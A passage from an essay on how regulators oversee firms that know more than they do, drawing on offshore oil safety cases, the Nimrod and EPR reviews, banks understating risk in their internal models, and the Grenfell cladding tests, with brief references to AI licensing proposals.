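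Coglianese and colleagues conclude that regulators need some private dealings with industry, and that rules requiring openness can get in the way. They accept that long relationships carry a risk of bias and advise regulators to check each source against others. This works less well if every firm with the relevant knowledge wants the same decision.

### Know-how that stays with people

Even a complete set of a developer's files would not contain everything the developer knows. Grossman touches on this problem with the example of a doctor who might have to give a patient four years of medical training before explaining a contribution to the study of ulcers. The doctor could put the knowledge into words, given enough time, but an engineer who can see that a test result looks wrong may be unable to explain how they can tell.

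Regulators mostly get this kind of knowledge from people. Coglianese and colleagues stress the value of a cooperative source who will explain the background to a fact. They also give examples of regulators hiring people from industry. The American road safety agency might never have finished a rule on tyre labelling without an official who had spent 35 years at a tyre company. The FDA put a former tobacco industry employee on its cigarette project. No one on the project team had been inside a cigarette plant until Philip Morris gave them a tour.

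Nobody has 35 years of experience with a new technology. The people with the most practical experience probably still work for the developers or have only recently left, and their knowledge may soon be out of date. Delegated certification lets aviation regulators draw on such people without hiring them.

### Making unfit developers exclude themselves

A regulator might not need to extract the developer's knowledge if it could make the developer act on it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. In the paper, the regulator can see only how an AI model behaves on test cases. It charges each provider a fee to enter the market and offers a menu of licences. Each licence sets the most that the provider may earn given its test results, up to a cap. The regulator aims to design the menu so that a provider that breaks the rule cannot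 expect to recover its fee, while one that meets the rule can expect a profit.

The test from the earlier example would do this. Suppose a licence is worth £10 million to a developer that passes and nothing to one that fails, and the entry fee is £6 million. A developer with a safe design expects to earn £9.5 million before the fee, so it enters, while one with an unsafe design expects £5 million and stays away. The regulator does not need to know which design is safe, and the developer's private knowledge affects its decision to enter even if nobody can write that knowledge down.

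The main theorem is that a suitable menu exists if and only if the set of test-result patterns that break the rule is closed and convex. "Closed" is a technical condition about borderline cases. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two patterns that break the rule also breaks it.

Lists of separate requirements usually fail this condition. Suppose a model must be more than 70% accurate for men and more than 70% accurate for women. One model scores 90% for men and 60% for women, and another scores 60% for men and 90% for women, so both break the rule. A provider that answers each query with one of the two at random scores 75% for each group and complies. But the value of any licence to this provider is the average of its values to providers that use only one of the models. If neither of those providers can recover the fee, this one can't either. The regulator must therefore either admit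 a provider whose model breaks the rule or turn away one that complies.

Singh and colleagues suggest two solutions. The regulator can treat every such mixture as a breach, which turns away some compliant providers, or it can replace the separate requirements with one weighted score. A simple average with a 70% threshold would be enforceable here, but both original models would pass with 75%. Most safety cases cover several hazards separately, so regulators of dangerous technologies would often face this choice.

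The method worked in a small experiment on classifying pictures of birds. A provider whose model relied on the background of the picture could not recover its fee, while one with a more robust model earned the maximum. Applying the method to a dangerous technology would require the strong assumptions that providers care only about expected profit from the licence and that one provider's outcome does not depend on what the others do. A developer that fears losing its place in a race might pay the fee even if it expected a loss. The tests must also be the regulator's own or agreed in advance. If the developer with the unsafe design could submit its best result from four private attempts, it would expect about £9.4 million and enter.

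Above all, the fee keeps out developers with unsafe designs only if they know their designs are unsafe. A developer that, like the regulator, thinks its design has an 80% chance of being safe expects to pass 86% of the time and earn £8.6 million. Every such developer would pay the £6 million fee, including the one in five whose designs are unsafe.

### What nobody knows yet

Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015) argue in *Regulation under Uncertainty* that regulators increasingly face dangers that no one has yet discovered. They distinguish this uncertainty from information asymmetry because neither the regulator nor the firms can anticipate what will go wrong, let alone estimate its probability.

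The paper attributes much of this uncertainty to how firms now innovate. Manufacturers develop products together with independent suppliers, and each firm keeps changing its own part. This speeds up improvement but also creates combinations whose behaviour nobody has examined. General Motors bought an innovative airbag that worked as intended on its own, but in some cars a faulty ignition switch turned it off just as the car crashed. Asking the airbag supplier for all its test results might well have revealed nothing wrong.

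A new product also has a short history. A review of American drug regulation cited by Sabel and colleagues found that clinical trials are too short to detect long-term effects and leave out patients with other illnesses who will later take the drug. A regulator with all the trial data could still miss a danger that appears after ten years. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to require further studies after it approves a drug.

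In the opinion article *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, Howell (2024) points out that even AI insiders are still learning what their systems can do. Howell criticises European and American rules for assuming that developers already have a clear idea of the risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise observes that transparency from developers can be only as useful as the information they have, and recommends third-party assessment to produce more.

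As a remedy, Sabel and colleagues propose that the regulator make firms search their own operations for hazards, much as a safety case does. Since any such search will miss some hazards, firms should also report failures that could lead to a catastrophe, trace the causes, warn others who might have the same problem and change the next design.

The paper's main evidence comes from Norway's offshore industry. Its regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, had a reputation as one of the best in the world, and the paper finds no sign that outside interests had captured it. Yet in May 2010, about a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico, gas surged up a well in the Gullfaks field. Only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe. The communication failures behind it, within the operating company and between the company and its suppliers, closely resembled those in a 2004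 near miss on the Snorre A platform. The regulator had demanded improvements after Snorre A but had not helped firms develop the ability to make them. The companies' reforms apparently caused further confusion and new risks.

Investigators had seen much the same failures six years before the Gullfaks incident, so the hazard was only partly unknown. The case is better evidence that an independent regulator can find out about a hazard and still fail to get firms to learn from it. Norwegian companies have since begun to share incident reports, but when the paper appeared, acting on them was voluntary.

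Once someone at a firm notices a problem, the firm knows something that the regulator does not and has the usual reasons to keep quiet about it. Before then, it is plausible that uncertainty makes firms more cooperative, as Sabel and colleagues expect, since a firm cannot exploit knowledge that it does not have. Even after an employee notices a problem, the firm's own managers may not hear of it. Faults in General Motors' internal systems for detecting errors delayed discovery of the airbag problem for a decade. Since 1997, American aviation has tried to deal with both obstacles by offering lenient treatment to airline employees who report departures from procedure that senior managers and the regulator would otherwise almost certainly never see. Representatives of the airline, the regulator and the employee's union then try to agree on a remedy, and the regulator decides if they cannot.

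## Can a regulator challenge an argument it could not have written?

A regulator's staff can sometimes find a fault in a safety argument that they could not have written. An inspector who could not design a fire wall may still notice that the operator tested it with a cooler flame than burning gas would produce. But someone has to read the argument closely, know where such arguments tend to fail, and have the power to reject it. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, an American presidential commission recommended something close to the British safety case. Much of the dispute that followed was over whether a government could find and pay people able to review safety arguments in this way.

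### Leveson's objections

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the commission but opposed the idea. She examined it in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and restated her objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

One objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. Engineers who set out to argue that a platform is safe will find plenty of reasons to think so, and Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias. Suppose the engineers who write safety cases overlook one serious hazard in ten. If reviewers independently overlooked one in ten as well, only one hazard in 100 would escape both. But a reviewer who starts from the engineers' list of hazards might miss seven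 in ten of those the engineers missed, and then seven in 100 would escape both.

Leveson also thinks assessing safety cases demands impossible expertise. Officials who enforce a detailed code can learn the methods in it, but those who assess safety cases must judge whatever method the applicant picks. She doubts that she could do this well, or that people who could would accept American government pay. She recalls a European regulator who told her that systems in his industry had become too complex for officials to understand, so they accepted calculations showing a low enough probability of failure. She asked how they could know whether the calculations were reasonable without understanding the design, and he had no answer.

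Her remaining practical objection is that safety cases need far more staff than the United States would pay for. She expects oversight to decay without enough staff, and she prefers detailed rules based on past accidents.

Rules based on past accidents also have problems with new technology. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, discusses the guidelines for airliner software, which set 71 objectives for the most critical programs. At the time, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, as opposed to faulty requirements for it. Rushby points out that this record may be a poor guide to new kinds of system. An official who cannot judge a developer's argument about a new technology would presumably also struggle to write good rules for it.

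### What Hopkins and Wilkinson replied

Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that bias is a problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) dismiss some objections as resting on false premises, such as the belief that firms only write the case after finishing the design, but they find the objection about bias credible.

The most direct reply came from Peter Wilkinson, who worked for HSE's Offshore Safety Division from 1991 to 2001 and later led the design of Australia's offshore regulator. His *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, first written in 2011, argues that bias is the reason Britain and Australia insist on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He criticizes Leveson for paying too little attention to the regulator's part, and he thinks offshore regulators in both countries had somewhat higher quality, status and pay than those in the United States. He notes that prescriptive rules also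 rest on an untested claim that a firm that follows them will be safe.

This answers the objection about authors better than the one about reviewers. A well-paid inspector can still start from the operator's list of hazards and end up seeing the platform as the operator does. Leveson had cited civil aviation for its excellent record and prescriptive rules. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014), another engineer on the mailing list, asked why, if bias was so serious, it did not cripple American civil aviation, where company engineers approve designs on the regulator's behalf. His question shows that her objection applies to more than safety cases, but it gives no reason to think the bias is less likely.

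Wilkinson has a stronger answer to another of Leveson's examples, the American navy's submarine safety programme, which has an outstanding record without safety cases. One organisation runs those submarines, which belong to a few classes, whereas offshore platforms have many owners and usually differ in design and equipment even when they look alike. Detailed rules suit the submarines because the technology is uniform, which is the reason Coglianese and Lazer gave.

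Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, tried to explain to American officials what a safety case regime requires. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, lists five features and argues that a regime needs all of them:

1. Operators must identify major hazards, choose controls and make sure that the controls keep working.
2. Workers take part in preparing the case, and inspectors consult their elected representatives.
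3. The operator must make its case to the regulator, which accepts or rejects it.
4. The regulator is competent, independent and well resourced.
5. The operator has a general duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable.

Hopkins thought the United States already had the hazard analysis and at least some of the worker involvement, but lacked the other three. He warned that many governments pass the legislation and assume they have finished. Assessing a safety case takes a high level of expertise, and without it acceptance becomes a rubber stamp.

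Hopkins and Leveson both believe that the approach fails without a large body of expert officials. Hopkins concludes that the United States should build one, but Leveson thinks it never will.

### Finding a flaw without writing a better case

A regulator can meet the demand for expertise more easily if it does not have to produce its own argument. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, distinguishes two ways of attacking a safety argument. A rebuttal is evidence that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting challenge casts doubt on whether the evidence supports the conclusion, without showing that the conclusion is false.

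The operator described earlier put the chance of a deadly platform fire at 1 in 10,000 a year, which gave it a strong case for leaving out a fire wall. An inspector could rebut that estimate with records of several such fires on similar platforms. More often, the inspector would have no such records but might notice that the operator had taken its leak data from newer platforms with lower gas pressures, which would undercut the estimate. The inspector could then send the case back without knowing the true probability or how to calculate it.

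Undercutting still requires knowledge, because the inspector has to realise that pressure matters. Finding a flaw also does not tell the inspector how serious it is. Rushby observes that there is no satisfactory, generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof, as all safety cases do. An inspector who finds three weak steps in a long case has no formula for deciding whether to reject it.

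A general duty makes it easier to act on such doubts. Hopkins illustrates this with a dispute over BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion in 2005 killed 15 people. In 2009 the American workplace safety agency proposed a further $87 million in fines, partly because existing relief valves fell short of an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice, and that valves at most American refineries did not meet it either. Under a British-style duty, BP would have gained little from disputing the standard's status, because the question would have been whether better valves were reasonably practicable.

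In such a dispute, the regulator can point to what good firms already do. Hopkins reports that HSE at first championed cost-benefit calculations as a test of ALARP but came to rely increasingly on good industry practice. An inspector needs much less expertise to compare a valve with a published standard than to check a risk model. Relying on good practice also makes the regime more like a prescriptive one. With a new technology, there may be no good practice to compare with, and the inspector must then judge the argument itself.

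### How many inspectors would it take?

Barrell reported that when HSE took over offshore safety after the Piper Alpha disaster, officials considered it essential to increase the number of inspectors and specialists substantially. By the time of Deepwater Horizon, the gap in staffing between the North Sea and Gulf of Mexico regulators was very wide. The main figures come from Leveson, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (October 2010), and *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), in which Steinzor, a law professor, argues against importing the British system.

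| Country | Staff | Installations | Installations per person | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 100 | 105 | 1 | Leveson, 2014 |
| Britain | Not given | Not given | 3 | Los Angeles Times, 2010 |
| United States | Not given | About 3,400 | 56 | Los Angeles Times, 2010 |
| United States | 55 | 3,500 | 63 | Steinzor, 2011 |
| United States | About 60 | 3,500 | 58 | Leveson, 2014 |

The Norwegian figure covers everyone who worked on audits and compliance, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, while the American figures cover only inspectors. Steinzor quotes newspaper reports that American inspectors started the job with little or no experience of deep-water drilling and mostly checked hardware.

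Leveson writes that Britain had about as many inspectors as oil rigs, while the Los Angeles Times found one inspector for every three installations. Both can be right if Leveson uses "rigs" more narrowly, for example to mean drilling rigs and the larger staffed platforms. The newspaper also reports that the Gulf had about ten times as many platforms as British waters, which implies about 340 British platforms and 110 inspectors. Offshore Technology gives a figure of 250 British platforms, which would mean about 80 inspectors. The newspaper's ratio is safer to use because Leveson gives no count of either inspectors or rigs.

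The United States would have needed more than 1,100 inspectors to match Britain's ratio of one for every three installations. Steinzor concluded that even a minimal safety case regime would require an increase "by orders of magnitude". But most of the Gulf platforms stood in shallow water, and many were presumably small. The newspaper also reports that about 27,000 people worked in the British North Sea and 35,000 in the Gulf, which works out to roughly one inspector for every 240 workers in Britain and one for every 570 in the United States. Matching Britain's ratio of inspectors to workers would have taken about 150 American inspectors. The United States probably needed between 150 and 1,100, since even a small platform needs some attention but not a 500-page safety case. The government collects royalties on the oil, so it could probably have afforded the lower end of that range.

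All these figures are more than a decade old. Operators have since removed many old Gulf platforms, so the number of platforms per inspector would have fallen even without new hiring.

The American offshore regulator had a reason besides money to do few audits. Hopkins quotes James Watson, who then ran the agency, on its new management rules: "We will do very few audits ourselves." Watson thought companies would leave safety to the government if officials did more. Lord Cullen also wanted companies to take responsibility for safety, but he combined this with a regulator that could refuse operators' safety cases.

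When a new technology has only a few developers, the expertise of the regulator's officials matters more than their number, and the regulator would have to compete with those developers to hire experts.

### Who else can read the case?

Outsiders might catch a flaw that officials miss, but only if they can read the argument. Steinzor reports that British offshore safety cases were strictly confidential. Company managers, their consultants and the assigned officials could see the whole document, as could a worker representative in limited circumstances, but academics, insurers and campaigners could not. She contrasts this with American air and water pollution permits, which are always public. Leveson notes that most aircraft design details are also commercial secrets.

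This objection matters for reviewers' bias because, if a small group of officials comes to share the operator's assumptions, there is nobody else to question those assumptions. Publishing everything might make firms write more guardedly, and some details could help a saboteur. These are reasons to withhold certain passages, but they hardly justify keeping hundreds of pages from every outside expert.

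Steinzor's objection to the British risk figures is weaker. She writes that operators need spend no more than £1 million (about $1.6 million) for each life saved, and compares this with the $8.8 million that the American environmental agency used. But she also reports that British guidance generally multiplies the value of a life by six when judging whether a cost is too high, which gives about $9.5 million, slightly more than the American figure.

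### Nimrod and the EPR

Two British cases, the Nimrod military aircraft and the EPR nuclear reactor design, show what outside challenge can add.

The Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, had been in service for more than 30 years when its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005. They had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but no outside regulator. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. BAE Systems handed over its work with about 40% of the hazards still open and 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. According to Hopkins, the customer then approved the case at a "customer acceptance conference" without proper scrutiny.

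On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. In his review, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Hawkins notes that he also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if those responsible had prepared the case with proper skill and care.

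EDF and Areva, the French designers of the new EPR reactor, submitted it to the British nuclear regulator, then part of HSE, for assessment before anyone could build one in Britain. Reactors have a control system for normal operation and a separate safety system that takes over if something goes wrong. In the EPR, both were largely computerised, with many connections between them. In 2009 the British inspectors objected that the two might fail together. That November they issued a joint statement with the French and Finnish regulators, who had similar concerns. The designers agreed to add a back-up safety system that did not use computers and to restrict communication between the existing systems. The British regulator gave the design final approval in December 2012.

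The inspectors had weakened the argument, which depended on the control and safety systems failing independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control system fails dangerously once in 1,000 years and the safety system fails on one in 10,000 of the occasions when the reactor needs it. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in ten million years. But if 1% of control failures also disable the safety system, the two fail together about once in 100,000 years, or 100 times as often. An inspector can see how much independence matters without being able to write either system's software, and can ask the designers to demonstrate that the failures are independent.

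The nuclear regulator had several advantages that the Nimrod's reviewers lacked. It employed its own specialists, was separate from both the designers and the future operator, and could withhold approval. It also acted while the reactor was still being designed, when changes were relatively cheap. The Ministry of Defence was judging an aircraft it already relied on, so finding a serious fault might have meant grounding the fleet. QinetiQ's role shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough unless someone makes sure the adviser does the work.

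The inspectors were also familiar with this kind of problem, even though the EPR was a new design. Britain's Sizewell B power station, which opened in 1995, already had a computerised protection system with a non-computerised back-up, and the nuclear industry had long accepted that protection should be independent of control. A regulator facing the first system of its kind would have fewer established principles to test it against.

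Wilkinson calls the Nimrod a seriously flawed example of a safety case regime and thinks Leveson relies on it too heavily. This is a fair defence of the British offshore regime, which does have an outside regulator, but not of a government that adopts safety cases without one.

### When the plant no longer matches the argument

A regulator can review a safety case thoroughly and still learn little about what happens to the plant afterwards. Some of the first North Sea cases described improvements that did not yet exist. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* explains that operators could not finish all the work needed to reach ALARP by the November 1995 deadline. HSE therefore accepted many cases on the basis that operators would keep improving the analysis and sometimes the equipment.

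HSE's Key Programme 3 (KP3), an inspection of ageing North Sea installations reported in 2007, showed how far conditions could differ from the documents. Steinzor reports that inspectors rated the physical state of the plant as poor on more than half of the installations, and Offshore Technology puts the share below the desired standard at nearly 60%. Companies said the neglected equipment was not critical to safety. HSE rejected this because equipment that seems unimportant can affect critical systems in a major accident.

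Some critical equipment was also in poor condition. Each platform has a temporary refuge where the crew can shelter, with a ventilation system that must shut out smoke and gas. Inspectors found some degree of failure in 64% of their tests of these systems. If a refuge let in gas, a safety case that relied on the crew sheltering there until the lifeboats were ready would have been wrong, however good its fire calculations were.

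Other failures began in the operators' documents. Many of their performance standards, such as how fast a valve must close, were too vague to measure. One operator used the same standard on all its installations even though the systems differed and safety cases are supposed to draw on site-specific knowledge. Operators also relied too heavily on written risk assessments to justify running with degraded equipment.

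According to Paterson's summary, HSE traced the problems to three underlying causes: companies did not audit themselves well or learn from what they found, their engineers had lost influence, and senior managers did not fully understand the risks of operating with degraded safety equipment. Steinzor adds that companies had shed many workers when oil prices were low in the 1990s and were now short of engineers. Some platforms did not have enough beds for visiting maintenance technicians.

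Steinzor treats KP3 as strong evidence against safety cases, while Paterson considers the approach sound and blames the way companies and the regulator were applying it. The KP3 inspections cannot settle the disagreement, because Steinzor has no comparable survey of platforms under the American rules. They do show that reviewing documents was not enough. The regime had been running for more than ten years before HSE established how widespread the decay was, and it did so by sending people to test equipment. Hopkins wants regulators to routinely check on site that each control in the safety case works.

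The industry did respond. Ian Whewell, who oversaw KP3 as head of HSE's Offshore Safety Division, told Energy Voice when he retired that he was largely pleased with the progress, but he warned companies never to conclude that they had solved the problem.

### Regulators that keep asking for more

A regulator that cannot tell a good argument from a bad one can keep asking for more evidence instead of accepting everything. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government had appointed to review nuclear regulation, said the sector focused too much on paperwork and too little on real safety, and was deeply conservative about innovation. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* describes a meeting in June 2026 at which about 30 senior people from hazardous industries and their regulators discussed whether the same was true elsewhere.

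Participants said that firms increasingly understood ALARP to mean "as low as the regulator will permit". Inspectors reached different conclusions about the same installation, and operators who asked for clarity were sometimes told that only a court could decide. Since only the operator bears the consequences of getting it wrong, it is usually safer for the operator to do whatever the inspector seems to want. Many participants work for firms that would save money if regulators asked for less, although the forum reports that nobody argued for less regulation.

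An inspector can make excessive demands in good faith. Suppose another study would cost an operator £5 million and might reveal a fault that would otherwise cause £100 million of harm. An inspector who understands the design well puts the chance of finding such a fault at 1 in 1,000. The study is then worth £100,000, and its cost is 50 times the benefit, which is grossly disproportionate. A less experienced inspector who thinks the chance might be 1 in 10 values the same study at £10 million and asks for it. The operator pays for the study, so the inspector has little reason to find out which estimate is better.

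The extra evidence makes the documents longer. Steinzor cites a consultant's estimate from around 2010 that the safety case for a medium-sized North Sea platform ran to between 390 and 610 pages. The Hazards Forum now puts the range for offshore cases at 400 to 800 pages and notes that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one. Firms are reluctant to revise such documents because a revision can reopen questions that the regulator had settled. Regulators that demand more evidence may therefore be making safety cases more likely to fall out of date, which was one of the problems behind KP3.

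Haddon-Cave found much the same preoccupation with paperwork in the Nimrod case, where there was no outside regulator, so strict regulators are not its only cause. In both cases, people produced documents to get approval, and nobody with enough knowledge asked whether the documents made the system safer.

It can be hard to tell whether a regulator has asked for too much. The EPR's extra back-up system cost money, and its value depends on how often the two computerised systems would have failed together, which nobody can measure directly. But the inspectors had a specific reason to worry about such a failure and asked for something that would address it, which makes their request much easier to defend than a general request for more analysis.

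The Hazards Forum's participants thought inspectors who had never worked in the industry they oversee were poorly placed to make proportionate decisions. They also warned that experienced people are retiring from the nuclear industry faster than firms can replace them. Regulators could hire more of these experienced people, but inspectors who have spent their careers in an industry may have absorbed its assumptions about what is safe.

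## Do firms shade the evidence when their own assessment decides?

Firms do shade their assessments when the result decides how much they must spend on safety, and the best measurements come from banking. Since 2007, large banks have been able to use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need. Economists can check those models against actual results because borrowers default and traders lose money often enough. Safety engineers can seldom check their assessments this way. In the building industry, manufacturers had misled the market about their products for years before the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people.

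### How a lower estimate saves a bank money

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Governments tend to rescue failing banks, so banks have a reason to hold less capital than the public would want. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on international minimums for capital. Under its first accord, in 1988, a bank that lent €100 to a company generally needed €8 of capital, whether the company was sound or close to failure.

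As an alternative, the second accord, Basel II, let a bank use its own model to estimate each borrower's probability of default within the next year, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. The supervisor had to approve each model first, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model for at least three years. As in a safety case, the firm did the analysis and the regulator reviewed it.

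Banks estimated a 0.38% probability of default for a typical German company loan, which required them to hold €5.19 of capital for each €100 lent without collateral. An estimate of 0.54% would have required €6.09. A bank with €10 billion of such loans would therefore need €90 million less capital if it reported the lower figure. Under the capital formula, a small cut in the estimate reduces required capital most for the safest borrowers. Many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters, for supervisors to check.

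### German loans before and after approval

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used Germany's phased introduction of these rules as a natural experiment. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 chose the new method and moved their loans to it one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. These banks also estimated default probabilities for the loans they had not yet moved, but those estimates did not affect their capital requirements.

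Between 2008 and 2012, the banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans whose estimates set their capital requirements, but 2.6% of those loans defaulted. For loans whose estimates did not yet affect capital, the banks were slightly too cautious, reporting 2.6% when 2.2% defaulted.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of company, so Behn and colleagues also compared banks that lent to the same company in the same year. A default on one of a company's loans normally counts as a default on all of them, so the banks were estimating the same probability. Banks reported a probability 22 to 29% lower where it determined their capital.

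The gap was widest for the loans that banks rated safest. The table divides the loans under the new method into four equal groups.

| Reported probability of default | Actual defaults as a multiple of the reported figure | Capital per €100, using reported figures | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
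| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

With actual default rates, these banks would have needed about €34.7 billion, or 76%, more capital for the unsecured part of the loans. Bad modelling does not explain the shortfall, because the approved models were better at identifying which borrowers would default than those still awaiting approval, even though they underestimated the overall level of risk.

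Another possible explanation is a "winner's curse". A bank whose model happens to underestimate a company's risk will offer it the best terms and win its business, so banks will end up holding the loans whose risk they underestimate. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out. But banks with less capital also reported lower probabilities of default for the same company, which fits an attempt to save capital better than it fits chance error.

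Banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new method, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, and Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the true risk. But the researchers had interest rates for only a small part of the sample, and the staff who price a loan may not be the ones who run the model.

The shading was hard for supervisors to see because it was mostly in new loans. Estimates did not fall when existing loans moved to the new method, where a drop would have attracted attention. By 2009, banks had underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more than on loans made in the year before. Supervisors also looked at models one at a time and did not see the interest rates on the loans. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud, and they say their results fit either a captured supervisor or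 a naive one.

### Several banks rating one borrower

When several banks in the United States share a large loan, supervisors collect each bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default, so the estimates can be compared without data on actual defaults. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of 15 banks for 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013 with the median for each loan. On average, the most optimistic bank reported probabilities 25% below the median and the most pessimistic 69% above it.

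Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave risk estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital and banks with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by a third. The link was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. It also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so permanent differences in how relaxed banks are about risk cannot fully explain it.

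This method shows which banks are optimistic compared with others, but not which are right. If every bank shaded its estimates down, the median would also be too low. Banks can also disagree honestly. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues link disagreements between banks to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives.

Both loan studies found more shading at banks with less capital, but they conflict on which loans were shaded most. Behn and colleagues found the most shading on the safest loans, while Plosser and Santos found that banks short of capital shaded more on risky ones. Both explain their result by the shape of the same formula. A small cut in the estimated risk saves more capital on a safe loan, so a risky loan needs a larger cut to save the same amount. Because this explanation can account for opposite results, it does not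 lend much support to either.

### Trading losses

Trading is a faster test, because a bank's estimate can prove wrong the next day. Each bank reports its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100, and its capital requirement is a multiple of that figure. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that estimates accurately should have losses above its figure 0.63 times a quarter on average.

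Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.09 a quarter before the financial crisis, 1.52 in 2007–09 and 0.15 afterwards. Banks' risk figures were therefore too cautious in calm years and too low during the crisis, when supervisors most needed them to be accurate.

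Turbulent markets would have caused some of that rise at any bank. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at whether a bank had more breaches after its own capital fell, allowing for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. A fairly large fall (one standard deviation) led to about 1.2 more breaches in the next quarter, against an overall average of 0.54. They estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%. Riskier trading alone should not produce this result, because an honest bank that takes more risk also reports a higher value-at-risk.

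The penalty for breaches comes late. The multiple used to set capital starts at three and can rise to four if a bank has too many breaches in a year. A bank short of capital can report a low figure now and risk a penalty later, when capital may be easier to raise. Begley and colleagues also found that banks already likely to pass the penalty threshold, which had less to lose from further breaches, went on to have many more breaches than banks just below it. This is their weakest evidence, because it rests on only 24 observations and some of those banks may have had worse models.

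Banks can lower the risk they report without breaking a rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that the choice of simulation method and the length of the historical record affected how much risk a bank reported, and that banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their risk models against profit figures that included fees and commissions. That income can offset a trading loss, so a bad model could pass the test.

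### Inspecting the models, then limiting them

Supervisors first tried to correct the models. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2021) reported on 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks, which took five years and produced more than 5,000 findings. The corrections raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. Banks calculate their capital on the total of these assets. Corrections to random errors should have roughly cancelled out, although inspectors presumably looked harder for underestimates than for excessive caution.

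In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to limit how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. Under the resulting "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the total that the standard formula would give (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026, *Do Not Blame Basel*). In the Committee's example, a bank's models give risk-weighted assets of 76 and the standard formula gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, or 101.5, so with a capital requirement of 8% the bank needs 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08.

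This bank gains nothing by shading its estimates below 101.5, and the supervisor does not have to find out which of the bank's models are wrong. But a bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold capital against risks it does not have.

Regulators are introducing the floor slowly. The European Union set it at 50% in 2025 and plans to raise it to 72.5% by 2030, but banks are lobbying to weaken it, which Arnal and Lannoo oppose. Britain's version of the rules takes effect on 1 January 2027, two years later than first planned, according to Eurofi (2026). In March 2026 American regulators proposed going further by removing most internal models for the largest banks, except those for trading risk. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) point out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal set no deadline.

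### Grenfell Tower

Under English building rules, a building's outside walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking into account its height, use and position. Official guidance described ways to meet this goal. For tall buildings, one way was to build a sample of the complete wall and pass a large-scale fire test. Manufacturers paid for the tests and certificates that supported their products.

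On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats, spread to cladding that the owner had added in a recent refurbishment. In its September 2024 final report, the public inquiry blamed the choice of combustible materials partly on "systematic dishonesty" by the companies that made and sold them, and described three main cases.

- **Arconic** made the cladding panels, which had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Builders could rivet the panels flat or fold them into shallow trays called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. From 2005 Arconic had test results showing that the cassettes behaved far worse in a fire. It did not give these results to the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifying body, which in 2008 issued a certificate covering both forms.
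- **Celotex** made most of the insulation. A wall containing it failed the large-scale test in early 2014. For a second test that May, Celotex put fire-resistant boards in critical positions, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the formerly state-owned laboratory that ran the test, was complicit.
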